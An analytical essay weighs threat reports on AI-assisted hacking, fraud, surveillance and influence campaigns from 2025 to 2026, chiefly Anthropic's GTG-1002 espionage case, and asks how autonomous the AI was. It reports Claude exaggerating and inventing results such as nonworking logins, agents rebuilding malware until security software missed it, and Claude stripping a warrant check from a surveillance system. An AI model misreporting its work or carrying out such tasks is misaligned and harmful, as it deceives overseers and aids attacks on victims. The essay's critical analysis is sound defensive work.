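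Later evidence on how much skill such attacks require is mixed. After the espionage case that autumn, Anthropic and outside experts said that effective AI-driven attacks still require skilled humans, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. By September 2026, Anthropic was writing that criminals who work in the vibe-hacking style very often may not understand the networks they attack and leave the specifics to the AI, but those were different criminals using models from a year later. For the summer of 2025, the safer guess is that AI gave a capable hacker a great deal of extra labour. We can infer little from that about what a beginner could have done with the same tools.

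### How often did Claude fail?

Anthropic gives no failure rate for the campaign. Apart from disguises that did not work, and abandoned targets and broken tools in a simulated log, its August report mentions hardly any failures, which would be unusual for a month of work by anyone. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025, about three months after it identified this one, and found that Claude had frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, for instance by claiming to have login details that did not work. Claude probably made similar mistakes here, and the investigators either did not look for them or left them out of the report.

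An extortionist can make many mistakes and still succeed. A wrong figure in a ransom note may not matter, and if one intrusion stalls, the attacker can move on to another organisation. Claude scanned thousands of systems, and Anthropic counted 17 organisations. That count would be the same even if Claude had failed against most of the others it tried.

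## How much of the 2025 espionage campaign did AI run by itself?

In November 2025 Anthropic described a campaign in which, by its account, people did much less of the work than in the extortion case. It had detected the activity in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. (Its September 2026 report uses the name GTG-10002, apparently for the same group with an extra zero added.) The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but this estimate is weaker evidence about who ran the campaign than it seems.

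Few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Anthropic confirmed "a handful", and The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) puts the number at up to four, or about 13% of the 30 targets. But Anthropic banned accounts as it found them during a ten-day investigation, so it may have cut short some intrusions that would have succeeded.

Anthropic's description of who was responsible has varied. In November 2025 it had "high confidence" that the group was state-sponsored. In a witness form for a House hearing that December, Graham (2025), who heads the company's Frontier Red Team, called the campaign "CCP-sponsored", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. By September 2026 Anthropic was calling it a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those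 of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. He said there was more evidence that he couldn't disclose. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington told The Wall Street Journal that China opposes all cyberattacks and accused the United States of smearing it. If Anthropic is right about state sponsorship, the case is about how AI helps well-resourced professionals, and beginners may get much less help from AI.

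### A button, a framework and several approvals

The operators built a framework, software that ran attacks in stages and used Claude at each one. A person entered a target and clicked a button. The framework then had Claude work on several targets in parallel, with subagents handling separate jobs such as scanning a network or testing a password. Claude used ordinary security tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. At certain points Claude reported back and waited for a person to respond. The table is based on Anthropic's full report and Klein's description of the reviews.

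| Stage | Claude's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Almost none | Picked the organisation and started the framework |
| Surveying it | Mapped its systems and looked for weak points | Reviewed the findings before the next stage |
| Breaking in | Found a weakness, then wrote and tested code to exploit it (1 to 4 hours in one example) | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2 to 10 minutes) |
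| Moving through the network | Collected logins and tested where they worked | Reviewed the logins and authorised access to sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value (2 to 6 hours in one example) | Approved what to take (5 to 20 minutes) |
| Writing it up | Kept records at every stage | Apparently passed access on to other teams |

Anthropic's report leaves unclear whether Claude or the framework ran the operation. One paragraph describes Claude as the orchestration system, which broke attacks into tasks for subagents. The next describes it as an "execution engine" inside a larger system, where the framework tracked the attack, moved it from stage to stage and combined the results. If the first description is right, AI did much of the planning and coordination; if the second is right, people did that planning when they wrote the software,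 and Claude filled in the steps. Both are probably partly right, since Claude chose many of its own steps within a stage, but Anthropic does not say where the framework's role ended and Claude's began.

The evidence on record-keeping is clearer. Claude kept files on the systems it had found, the logins it had collected and the progress of each attack. Operators could use these files to resume after a break without reconstructing the information, and one operator could more easily take over from another. This is better evidence of coordination than anything in the extortion case. However, Anthropic documents this continuity over only "multiple days" and gives no start date for the campaign.

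Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part of the system, and that people did it. They also had to connect the tools and keep the servers behind them working. This work took coding skill and planning, and most of it happened before Claude's first scan.

### What the percentage counts

Tactical work means the hands-on steps of an attack, such as scanning, testing, copying and sorting. It excludes choosing the targets and, apparently, building the framework.

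Anthropic's full report applies the 80% to 90% figure to tactical work, but its news post applies it to "the campaign". The full report also puts the human share at 10% to 20% of "total effort". The two figures are shares of the same whole only if tactical work made up the total effort, which it didn't if building the framework was the hardest part.

Anthropic also doesn't explain what it counted. It could have been commands, requests, tasks or hours, and each would give a different answer. The company based its estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. In the table's two timed examples, people account for about 3% to 5% of the time spent if the shortest human times go with the shortest machine times and the longest with the longest. Measured in hours, AI's share of the work is therefore even higher than Anthropic claims, though it is much lower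 when measured in important decisions.

At the campaign's peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, so nobody could have typed each one. Anthropic argues that this pace proves the AI was working autonomously, but a simple script sending prepared requests would run just as fast, so the pace doesn't show how much Claude decided.

Suppose Claude does the scans, password tests and file searches that make up 90 of an operation's 100 actions. A person does the other 10, which are decisions such as choosing the target, judging whether a reported weakness is real and deciding when to stop. Suppose also that the operation succeeds only if all 10 decisions are right, and that they are independent. Someone who gets each decision right 95% of the time will succeed in about 60% of operations (0.95^10). If a model that is right 70% of the time takes over those decisions, automation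 rises from 90% to 100% of actions, but the success rate falls to about 3%.

The percentage can also change when nothing important does. If Claude runs 900 scans instead of 90 and the person still makes 10 decisions, the AI's share rises to about 99%. A figure of 90% can also understate the AI's autonomy if the person approves everything without reading it, because a line of code could replace him. These cases differ in how often people reject or correct Claude's proposals. The campaign's operators did so at least sometimes. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that their replies included telling Claude not to continue and asking whether it was sure.

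The count of human decisions is more useful than the percentage. Anthropic estimates that people had to intervene at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". In the full report, each new target starts its own campaign, so this probably means four to six decisions per target. If all 30 attacks had gone through every stage, people would have made 120 to 180 decisions, but most attacks failed and many presumably ended early.

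The group's working hours also suggest that human operators were important. According to Klein's account in CyberScoop, the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. He offered this as evidence of where the operators were, but it also bears on autonomy, because a system that needed little supervision could have run all night. In Anthropic's examples, Claude worked independently for one to six hours at a time, which would fit within an office day. This is weak evidence, since the operators may simply have preferred to watch. By 2026, Anthropic was describing another group whose agents kept working while its members were away.

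### Claude's false reports

People had to stay involved partly because Claude's reports were unreliable. Anthropic says Claude overstated or invented findings, including logins that did not work and supposedly important discoveries that turned out to be public information. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude might report getting into an internal system when it hadn't, and that this exaggeration was "what required the human review".

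Anthropic mostly describes the approval points as strategic decisions, but his explanation suggests that reviewers may also have had to catch false claims, which takes technical knowledge. An operator who knew little about networks could still have given approval, but would have passed more of Claude's mistakes on to the next stage.

Because some of Claude's reports were false, the operators had to carefully validate all of its claimed results, Anthropic writes. If Claude reports 20 working logins and five are false, somebody has to test all 20, because the false ones look like the rest. Anthropic doesn't give an error rate, estimate how many hours the checking took, or say how many attacks failed because of a false report. In its two timed examples, people spent at most 20 minutes reviewing hours of work, so the checking was either quick or not very thorough.

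Many results in hacking are easy to check. The framework could test whether a login worked, for example, and confirm that an attack had succeeded without relying on Claude's report. Mistakes of judgement are harder to catch. If Claude wrongly classes a stolen file as worthless, probably nobody will open it and discover the mistake.

Anthropic called the AI's invented results an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks. That was fair in 2025, but operators have since found ways to reduce the problem. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a criminal group whose workflow retested its agents' findings before reporting them, and an espionage group that told its agents to require evidence. These methods work best when a program can test the agents' claims.

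### What the critics objected to

Security researchers began criticizing Anthropic's report within a day, and many complained that it contained no technical indicators of the attack. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that it gave defenders nothing they could act on, CyberScoop reported. A consultant who goes by Kostas T called it "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack. Another specialist, djnn, pointed out that threat reports normally identify the tools used and the kinds of information stolen, and that outsiders could verify very little of this one. BleepingComputer says in *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) that it asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

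This objection is strong because other investigators had done better. The Stack contrasts the report with one Volexity had published a month earlier, which gave technical details and explained why Volexity also believed a China-linked group was using AI. One reason was that the group made nonsensical decisions.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but questioned what it had measured. She wrote that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to intervene or how reliable the results were. Readers would need those facts to interpret the 80% to 90% figure.

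Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted Anthropic's claim that AI did up to 90% of the work. He asked why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when everyone else gets "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips", according to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). His frustration was probably common, but he misread the figure, which describes how much of the work AI did, not how often it succeeded. Claude could have done nearly all the work and failed at much of it, which would fit the handful of successes against 30 targets.

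Other critics found the attacks ordinary. Beaumont said that the group was not "inventing something new", and Ars Technica reported that many researchers compared AI to Metasploit, a hacking toolkit that has been useful for decades without making attacks much more severe. Anthropic also reported that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source software, but saw this as the worrying part because other groups can get the same software. The critics are right that the techniques were old, but their comparison misses some of the labour that Claude saved. Claude read stolen data and picked out what a spy would want, which Metasploit does not do.

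Ars Technica also asked whether the attackers would have broken into more organisations with traditional methods. Nobody knows, because there is no comparison group. A low success rate may be acceptable to a group that can try many targets with little effort, though state spies who want to stay hidden have to weigh the risk of exposure.

Critics also questioned Anthropic's motive. The researcher Daniel Card called the report "marketing guff", and Semafor argued that the more apocalyptic AI marketing is, the better it works. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence, The Stack reported. LeCun was not neutral either, since Meta had released open models. Anthropic's commercial motive is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that the account is false.

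Some observers also wondered why Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose maker could watch them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that they must have wanted to be seen, perhaps to send Washington a message. It's also possible that they thought Claude Code was the best tool available and expected to avoid detection for long enough.

### Anthropic's answers, and what the 2026 reports settled

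Anthropic first wrote in its news post that Claude made "thousands of requests per second", then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. The first rate was too high by a factor of hundreds, and Anthropic had used the request rate as evidence of autonomy. The full report already had the lower rate, so the correction does not by itself undermine the 80% to 90% estimate.

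Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the missing indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has agreements. Some defenders could therefore act on them, but no one else can check Anthropic's account. He also claimed less autonomy than the company's headline did, saying that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic" and still needed a human operator. He thought the same work would have taken about 10 people without AI. Anthropic does not say how many operators the group had, so readers can't work out how many people the AI replaced.

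Tentler's disbelief looks much weaker now that Google and Acronis have found attackers' own setups for handing linked stages of an attack to AI. Anthropic also reports that free public frameworks now reproduce much of what GTG-1002 had to build, so the part Klein called the hardest is now easier to get. These findings make the 2025 account more plausible but cannot confirm its details.

The complaint about thin evidence still applies to GTG-1002. Anthropic published indicators for several groups in September 2026, but they were for newer cases. A later catalogue entry, MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, attributes the campaign to a "likely China nexus" group. Its summary closely follows Anthropic's account and is not a second investigation.

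The two sides have moved closer together on the question of ordinary tools. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that the attacks it was seeing were familiar but their economics had changed, and Beaumont had already said something similar about the techniques. Suspicion of commercial interest will remain as long as the main evidence comes from the company that sells the model.

Easterly's questions about measurement remain unanswered. Anthropic's 2026 report places operations on a range, from those that used Claude for conversation to those in which groups of agents worked with minimal supervision. This describes autonomy better than a single percentage, but it gives no new information about how often GTG-1002's operators overruled Claude. Anthropic could publish how many of Claude's proposals the operators approved, corrected and rejected, without naming a victim or releasing a prompt.

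## Can AI keep an intrusion or fraud operation running for weeks or months?

AI has supported intrusions and frauds for weeks or months, but in most documented cases people kept returning to it, or ordinary software restarted it on a schedule. Evidence of AI working alone for that long is limited and mostly concerns repetitive tasks. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, where Claude did most of the hands-on work, Anthropic documented only a few days of continuity. Other operators relied on Claude for much longer, some using it every working day.

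### Workers who needed Claude to keep their jobs

North Korea places workers in remote jobs at foreign technology companies under false identities, and their pay helps to fund its weapons programmes. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that such workers used Claude to invent work histories, pass interviews and do the job. About 80% of their use was consistent with already having a job. Front-end development (the parts of a program that users see) made up 61% of the activity, general programming 26%, interviews 10% and work on servers 3%.

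Anthropic concluded that these workers seemed unable to write code, fix errors or send a professional message without the model. The illustrative prompts it gives include questions about how to use Outlook and what a smiley means. Workers in the scheme used to train for years at institutions such as Kim Il Sung University, which probably limited how many the government could deploy. If Anthropic is right, AI has replaced much of that training for ordinary programming jobs. That would mean AI helped beginners, which the 2025 extortion case could not show.

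This conclusion is based on what the workers asked for. Anthropic cannot see what they did without help, and they had no reason to mention tasks they could do alone. The company also pooled many accounts, so the weakest workers may have skewed its description of the rest. It banned the accounts but does not report whether the workers then lost their jobs, which would have been a fair test of how much they depended on AI.

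Holding a job is still a demanding test of sustained support, because the employer sees the work and can end the contract. Anthropic, citing public reporting, says that some of the workers kept positions at Fortune 500 companies, but it doesn't say how long the scheme or any one job lasted. However, managers at the companies, who didn't know who the workers really were, did most of the planning and supervision. They set and ordered the tasks, reviewed the code and pointed out what was wrong, while Claude carried out tasks and helped find faults.

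### Nine months against Vietnamese targets

The same report describes a Chinese actor's nine-month campaign against Vietnamese targets. The actor appears to have broken into major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. Anthropic found that the actor had used Claude in 12 of the 14 categories of attacker activity in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Claude wrote scanning tools, interpreted the results and helped plan how to move between a victim's computers.

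The 12 categories show the range of Claude's help but not the amount, since one request in each would give the same count. Anthropic does not say how often the actor used Claude during the nine months. The actor already knew Windows, Linux, web applications and databases, and used Claude as an adviser, programmer and analyst. The actor therefore depended on AI much less than the North Korean workers did, and could probably have continued the campaign without it, though more slowly. Anthropic's investigators found the case through ad hoc searches and built new detection systems afterwards, which suggests that the company's existing systems were poor at spotting this kind of piecemeal use.

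### Records, schedules and repairs

By 2026 some operators had built systems that needed less of their attention. GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group that saved its target lists and instructions between sessions, ran five lines of work in parallel: attempting break-ins, surveying foreign government networks, looking for flaws in security products, developing malware and gathering public documents. It targeted roughly 50 organisations and got into several, including an education-technology company and a retailer.

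Anthropic describes several operators working as a team on this operation. It identified two of them as students, one of whom had been an intern at a Chinese security company. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) traces the operation to two undergraduates in Hunan, but Anthropic's account does not show two beginners doing the work of an intelligence agency.

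The group saved findings from each survey in a project memory, which reminded Claude of earlier work and widened the set of targets for the next survey. Separately, thirteen collection agents ran on a schedule without supervision. They downloaded public material, such as US military web pages and contract notices, and another process summarised it, scored it and sent digests to a portal. This is the clearest published example of AI work that continued by itself, but the work was repetitive and errors did little harm. If an agent missed a page on Monday, it could fetch the page on Tuesday.

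The search for software flaws involved more sustained problem-solving. Claude guessed where a flaw might be, wrote code to test the guess, ran the code against a copy of the product in the group's lab and revised it until it worked. One such workflow identified more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a month. Anthropic doesn't say how many were real, though the group confirmed several flaws in a different security product.

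A Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 used AI agents to revise its malware when security software detected it, repeating the process until the software no longer did. Attackers normally have to spend time and money on each new version. Scheduled jobs also renewed the group's stolen access and copied victims' files from cloud storage. People stepped in mainly to refine the stored instructions for this work.

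Here AI found and corrected failures during a running operation, which goes well beyond repairing single programs, as it did in the extortion case. As in that case, however, each attempt had a clear-cut result. Anthropic claims only that such attackers can "at least in theory" outpace defenders, and does not say how many times the agents rebuilt a tool or when the campaign began and ended. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) reports that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count also includes organisations that the group targeted in its planning and surveys.

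GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause), went after 42 targets in the spring of 2026 and broke into at least 14. The targets included European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The campaign ran for a month entirely on AI access keys stolen from other customers. Subagents surveyed the targets, reviewed code and vetted findings from several AI models. The hacktivist also built a search engine that combined the stolen records with older leaks, so that visitors could search by name for people linked to the targeted movement.

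Fourteen break-ins and a working search engine would be a lot for one person in a month, so Anthropic's claim of uplift is easier to believe here than for the extortion campaign. However, the company does not explain how it established that only one person took part.

### Campaigns made of many short jobs

Some criminals don't need an AI that can keep working on one victim for weeks. GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. In one break-in, they went from a single stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, they copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work.

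These operations kept going by finding new victims. One affiliate ran ten rented servers that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. An AI key stolen from one victim gave an attacker about three weeks of computing for attacks on others. Each job was short, and the next could start from a newly stolen login instead of the last job's unfinished work. An operation like this can run for months without a human or an AI following a long-term plan.

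A fraud can work the same way. The Chinese app studio that Anthropic calls GTG-15001 ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played about three-quarters of the people. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas and about 2.36 million messages, in conversations with at least 25,000 users. That is an average of at most 94 messages per user. The personas followed a fixed sequence of conversational stages set by the operators, and hired workers handled the video calls. The business may have lasted much longer than the two weeks Anthropic examined, but Claude only had to keep up many separate flirtations, not manage the business.

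### A surveillance system and one consultant

In GTG-50027, a consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude as the main engineering workforce for Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers all three of the country's mobile networks, which have roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic reports that the platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls, identifies speakers by voice when they change SIM cards, and matches people against the national biometric register. It also writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters. Claude removed the warrant requirement from that component at the consultant's request.

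Software of this kind would usually take a team months to build, and fitting so many parts together takes planning as well as code. But Anthropic does not report when the project started, how many sessions it took or how the consultant divided up the work. The project was probably long, but that is an inference, and the inference that Claude kept it organised is weaker. There may also have been more than one engineer, even though there was only one Claude account. Somebody also had to connect the platform to three phone companies and several state registers, and a language model could not provide that access.

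The platform and its AI models run on the customer's own computers. Banning the account stopped the consultant's design work with Claude but left the platform running. If a developer discovers a long project late, the operator may no longer need that developer's model.

### What investigators found on the attackers' own servers

All the cases described so far come from Anthropic's records. Three investigations from early 2026 relied instead on files that attackers left exposed or that researchers recovered from the attackers' servers.

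AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal or small group that got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. The attacker used models from at least two companies, one to write tools and plan attacks and another for extra help inside particular networks. The AI-written plans listed steps in order of priority, with time estimates and expected success rates. Amazon's investigators rate the attacker's own skill as low to medium and write that so many custom tools would normally suggest a well-resourced development team.

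The firewalls were easy targets because their login pages were open to the internet and their passwords were weak. The tools also failed in unusual conditions. Still, someone of modest ability kept an international campaign running for more than five weeks, which makes this case better evidence of what AI does for beginners than any of the state espionage cases.

In the second investigation, the security firm Gambit Security recovered files showing that an attacker had used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* supports the central finding with first-hand evidence, because Dragos assisted Gambit and itself examined the intrusion at a water utility. Second-hand accounts disagree about how many people were involved and how long the operation lasted. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to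 steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) describes a small group working for two and a half months. Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* describes a single operator working for seven or eight weeks, from late December to mid-February.

Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), a report on a piece of malware, gives the best view of AI as a planner. In late November 2025 a developer gave an AI coding tool a rough design and a small existing codebase, and asked for a plan. The tool produced schedules, task lists and coding rules for 20 weeks of work by three teams that did not exist, and the documents as a whole described more than 30 weeks of work. Check Point believes that one person probably directed the project. A week after the first plan, the malware was working and had grown to more than 88,000 lines of code. The malware's maturity had at first led the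 researchers to suspect a larger effort by an advanced actor, and the plans also seemed to point to a well-resourced organisation.

The code followed the written rules so closely that Check Point Research had little doubt about where it came from. When the researchers gave the recovered documents to the same coding tool, it began to produce similar code stage by stage. A new session, or even a stranger with the same tool, can therefore continue a project from a detailed plan. However, the plan's dates were useless as a forecast, and the developer still had to test the code, fit the parts together and refine the specifications.

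There is also some outside evidence that attackers use agents inside networks. Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) says that in the first half of 2026 its researchers first documented China-aligned groups using AI at several stages of their attacks. In some cases the groups deployed agents that surveyed networks and collected logins on their own.

### Long campaigns, shorter runs

Gambit's files allow a rough estimate of how long the AI worked between human instructions, which the length of a campaign doesn't show. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican* reports that Gambit counted 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands in 34 sessions, and that Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands. That averages 32 prompts per session and about five commands per prompt. These averages don't rule out a few long runs, but the overall pattern is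 of a person directing a very fast AI for weeks.

| Case | Length of the campaign | The AI's own runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese targets | Nine months | None described; Claude answered requests | Anthropic |
| Mexican agencies | Seven to eleven weeks | About five commands per prompt | Hackread, Live Science, Check Point |
| Firewalls | 38 days | Automated scanning; no run lengths given | AWS |
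| GTG-50029 | A month on stolen keys | Hours or days | Anthropic |
| GTG-50014 | At least three weeks | About 34 hours for one theft, nearly all by agents | Anthropic |
| GTG-10007 | Not stated; one workflow ran for at least a month | Scheduled collection with nobody supervising | Anthropic |
| VoidLink | One week to a working version | Probably one stage of the plan at a time | Check Point Research |

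The 34-hour theft is the longest single job with a stated duration. It must have run through at least one night, so the agents probably worked while the attackers slept, unless several people took turns. GTG-10007's scheduled agents may have operated for much longer, but each scheduled run started the same job again.

The stored records that link one session to the next help only if they are accurate. Suppose each session has a 2% chance of adding an unnoticed false statement to the project's memory. This figure is invented, because none of these reports includes data on how often a false record caused a mistake in a later session. At that rate, the chance of at least one such error is about 50% after 34 sessions and about 95% after 150. Errors that stay hidden for months matter most, and the published cases contain almost no information about them.

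### What happened at a hard obstacle

Amazon's case has the fullest record of failure because the attacker kept notes. The targets had repeatedly patched their software or closed the relevant entry points, and the attacker largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated methods. In the notes on one victim, the attacker concluded that the key systems were well protected. AWS reports that the attacker moved on to easier targets when it met strong defences, and concludes that its advantage came from efficiency and scale rather than greater skill.

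This attacker asked AI for help when stuck. In one case they gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach systems they couldn't get into. AWS does not say whether that plan worked, but it reports that the attacker struggled whenever conditions differed from the AI's plan and could not debug a failed attack. The models could write an accurate sequence of commands, but the attacker still had to work out why it had failed. A better model, or one with direct access to the error messages, might have gotten further.

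The same thing happened at the Mexican water utility. SecurityWeek reports that Claude, unprompted, singled out a system connected with the utility's industrial equipment. Claude researched the product, compiled lists of likely passwords and directed two rounds of automated guessing. Both rounds failed, and the attacker turned to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached any control systems.

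AI made it easy for GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, to repeat a successful attack, but neither AI nor persistence got the attacker into their main target, a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The attacker had found one method that worked against an AI company, and used it with slight changes against roughly thirty such companies in about four days. They also tried more than a dozen routes to the unreleased model. Anthropic says that every one failed, though it has an obvious interest in reporting that its own defences held.

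In other cases AI did get past hard problems. GTG-10007's workflow examined the same kind of network equipment for a month and found possible new flaws. The hacktivist used Claude to develop and debug an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in website software, and the attack succeeded against at least four sites. In both cases the operators had a test copy of the software, so the AI could fail repeatedly with little consequence and learn the result quickly. Each stage of the plan for VoidLink also ended with working code, which Check Point Research points out the developer could go back to if the AI broke something later.

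Moving on was also the sensible choice for a thief with thousands of other potential victims, so it does not prove that AI would have failed with more time. But these campaigns seldom tested whether AI could solve a particular problem that the operator could not avoid, and a project with no alternative targets usually faces such problems. The totals don't show how often AI failed, either. The attacker compromised more than 600 firewalls, but AWS does not say how many the attacker tried.

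### The decisions that people kept

People still controlled targets, money and the review of results in some highly automated operations. GTG-20006's agents could rebuild malware by themselves, but Anthropic found that a person made each targeting decision. GTG-10007's automated surveys covered governments in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia, while its members focused their hands-on break-ins on victims inside China.

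The reports don't establish why people kept these decisions for themselves. The operators may not have trusted the AI's judgement, as GTG-1002's apparently did not. If so, people will delegate more decisions as models improve. Or the operators may not have wanted to delegate the choice of whom to rob or spy on, since that choice was the purpose of the operation. In that case, people will keep making it however good the models become.

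Anthropic argues on economic grounds that autonomy and harm are "separate axes." Automation lowers the cost of an attack but leaves the possible gain about the same, so it becomes worthwhile to attack victims who once weren't worth the trouble. If so, more autonomy should first lead to more attacks on minor targets rather than worse attacks on major ones.

Two of its own cases show that a more autonomous operation is not necessarily more harmful. The thirteen collection agents worked without supervision and gathered documents that anyone could read. The consultant in Mali apparently directed Claude's work himself, and the result can be used to listen to a country's phones.

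## What does AI do in long-running influence operations?

In long-running influence operations, AI writes posts and articles and does office work such as staff contracts, performance reviews, sales pitches and progress reports. This makes them the digital operations most like running an organisation. A propaganda outlet has to publish every day, often with employees, a budget and a client who wants results, whereas a thief can move on when a target proves difficult. In most of the published cases, people decided what the operation was for and AI helped keep it running. Few real people paid attention to the output.

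### A model in charge of a hundred personas

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a business that spread political messages for clients in several countries. The business ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook, each with its own political persona. Claude wrote the personas' replies and decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore somebody else's post. Anthropic thought using Claude to make these decisions was new, and called Claude an orchestrator.

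Claude did replace some supervision, since a supervisor of a hundred paid commenters would make such decisions all day. But each decision was small, and a misplaced "like" did little harm to later work. The clients set the political aims, and Claude made routine decisions about how to carry them out.

The fake accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones. Nothing they posted went viral, and Anthropic believes the operator wanted steady, long-term engagement instead. "Engaged" may only mean that a fake account replied to a real user's post, which doesn't show that the user changed their mind.

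### Quotas, pitches and performance reviews

OpenAI's cases include more of the operators' internal documents. In June 2025 OpenAI reported on an operation it named Sneer Review, whose members wrote mostly in Chinese and used ChatGPT to produce comments for TikTok and X. They also used ChatGPT to draft an internal performance review that covered timelines, target platforms and account maintenance. The activity OpenAI's investigators saw online closely matched the procedures in the review, even though people have reason to exaggerate in such documents. One user claimed to work for China's Propaganda Department, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

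The same report covers High Five, an operation that OpenAI connected to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines. The operation used ChatGPT to analyse social media posts about President Marcos, suggest themes for replies and write thousands of short comments. It then used ChatGPT to write pitches and statistical analyses, probably for the company's current client and future ones, so AI had a part in the whole business, from research to sales.

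Some operations had several layers of staff. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes Trolling Stone, a campaign to defend Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader, after his arrest in Argentina. A contractor in Pakistan asked ChatGPT to help carry out written instructions that required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates. A Russian-speaking colleague used ChatGPT to translate further instructions into English. In No Bell, a probably Russian operation aimed at Africa, the user pasted a manager's edits and detailed feedback on articles into ChatGPT.

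The largest budget appeared in Fish Food, an operation OpenAI linked to Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. A user had ChatGPT edit a proposal for an election-interference team, apparently in Africa, with local agents and large events. The most ambitious of the user's projects had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the proposals. ChatGPT's editing was useful clerical help, but OpenAI does not report that it worked out the costs or managed the money.

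### The plan that ChatGPT refused

In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The user already had a draft with six elements, including negative comments, complaints from invented foreign residents and anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), but this seems to have changed little. OpenAI writes that the user returned about two weeks later and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered five of the six elements in the draft.

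The user may have planned the rest without AI or used another model. Other reports the user uploaded mentioned experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that can run on an organisation's own computers. If one of those models wrote the plan, OpenAI would have seen only the clerical work.

The status reports described a large bureaucracy. According to the user, 300 operators worked on influence operations in one province, other provinces had equivalent teams, and the staff could choose from more than 100 tactics. OpenAI matched some of the claims to activity online, including a fake obituary for a living dissident, but could not verify all of them. ChatGPT is known to have edited reports about this work, but it did not manage the operators.

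In June 2026, OpenAI described two clusters of accounts that used ChatGPT to edit work reports. The operators of the first probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They had ChatGPT write reports as well as edit them, and the reports covered how to build credible accounts, test topics and audiences, and keep the accounts going for a long time. The second cluster criticised American tariffs and technology policy.

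By contrast, the people behind the Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 built its elaborate part without ChatGPT. This was a supposed research body, the International Burke Institute, with a list of famous experts and an index that rated countries' "sovereignty". OpenAI had not seen a Russian operation go to such lengths before. In a sample of 36 articles from the institute's website, 34 were copies of other people's work. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the site, draw logos for a dozen Telegram channels and repeatedly summarise the channels' activity in Russian.

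### Personnel files, doctrine files and a shared agent

Anthropic's September 2026 report has stronger evidence of AI in management. In GTG-04001, a Russian-run radio operation, Claude helped score employees and choose whom to fire. The operator, a Russian speaker in Bangui, also used Claude for the daily output of Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the Central African Republic. Claude drafted a three-strike dismissal procedure and contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Anthropic reports that when Claude objected that the scoring had a political slant, the operator gave the criteria neutral names but kept them.

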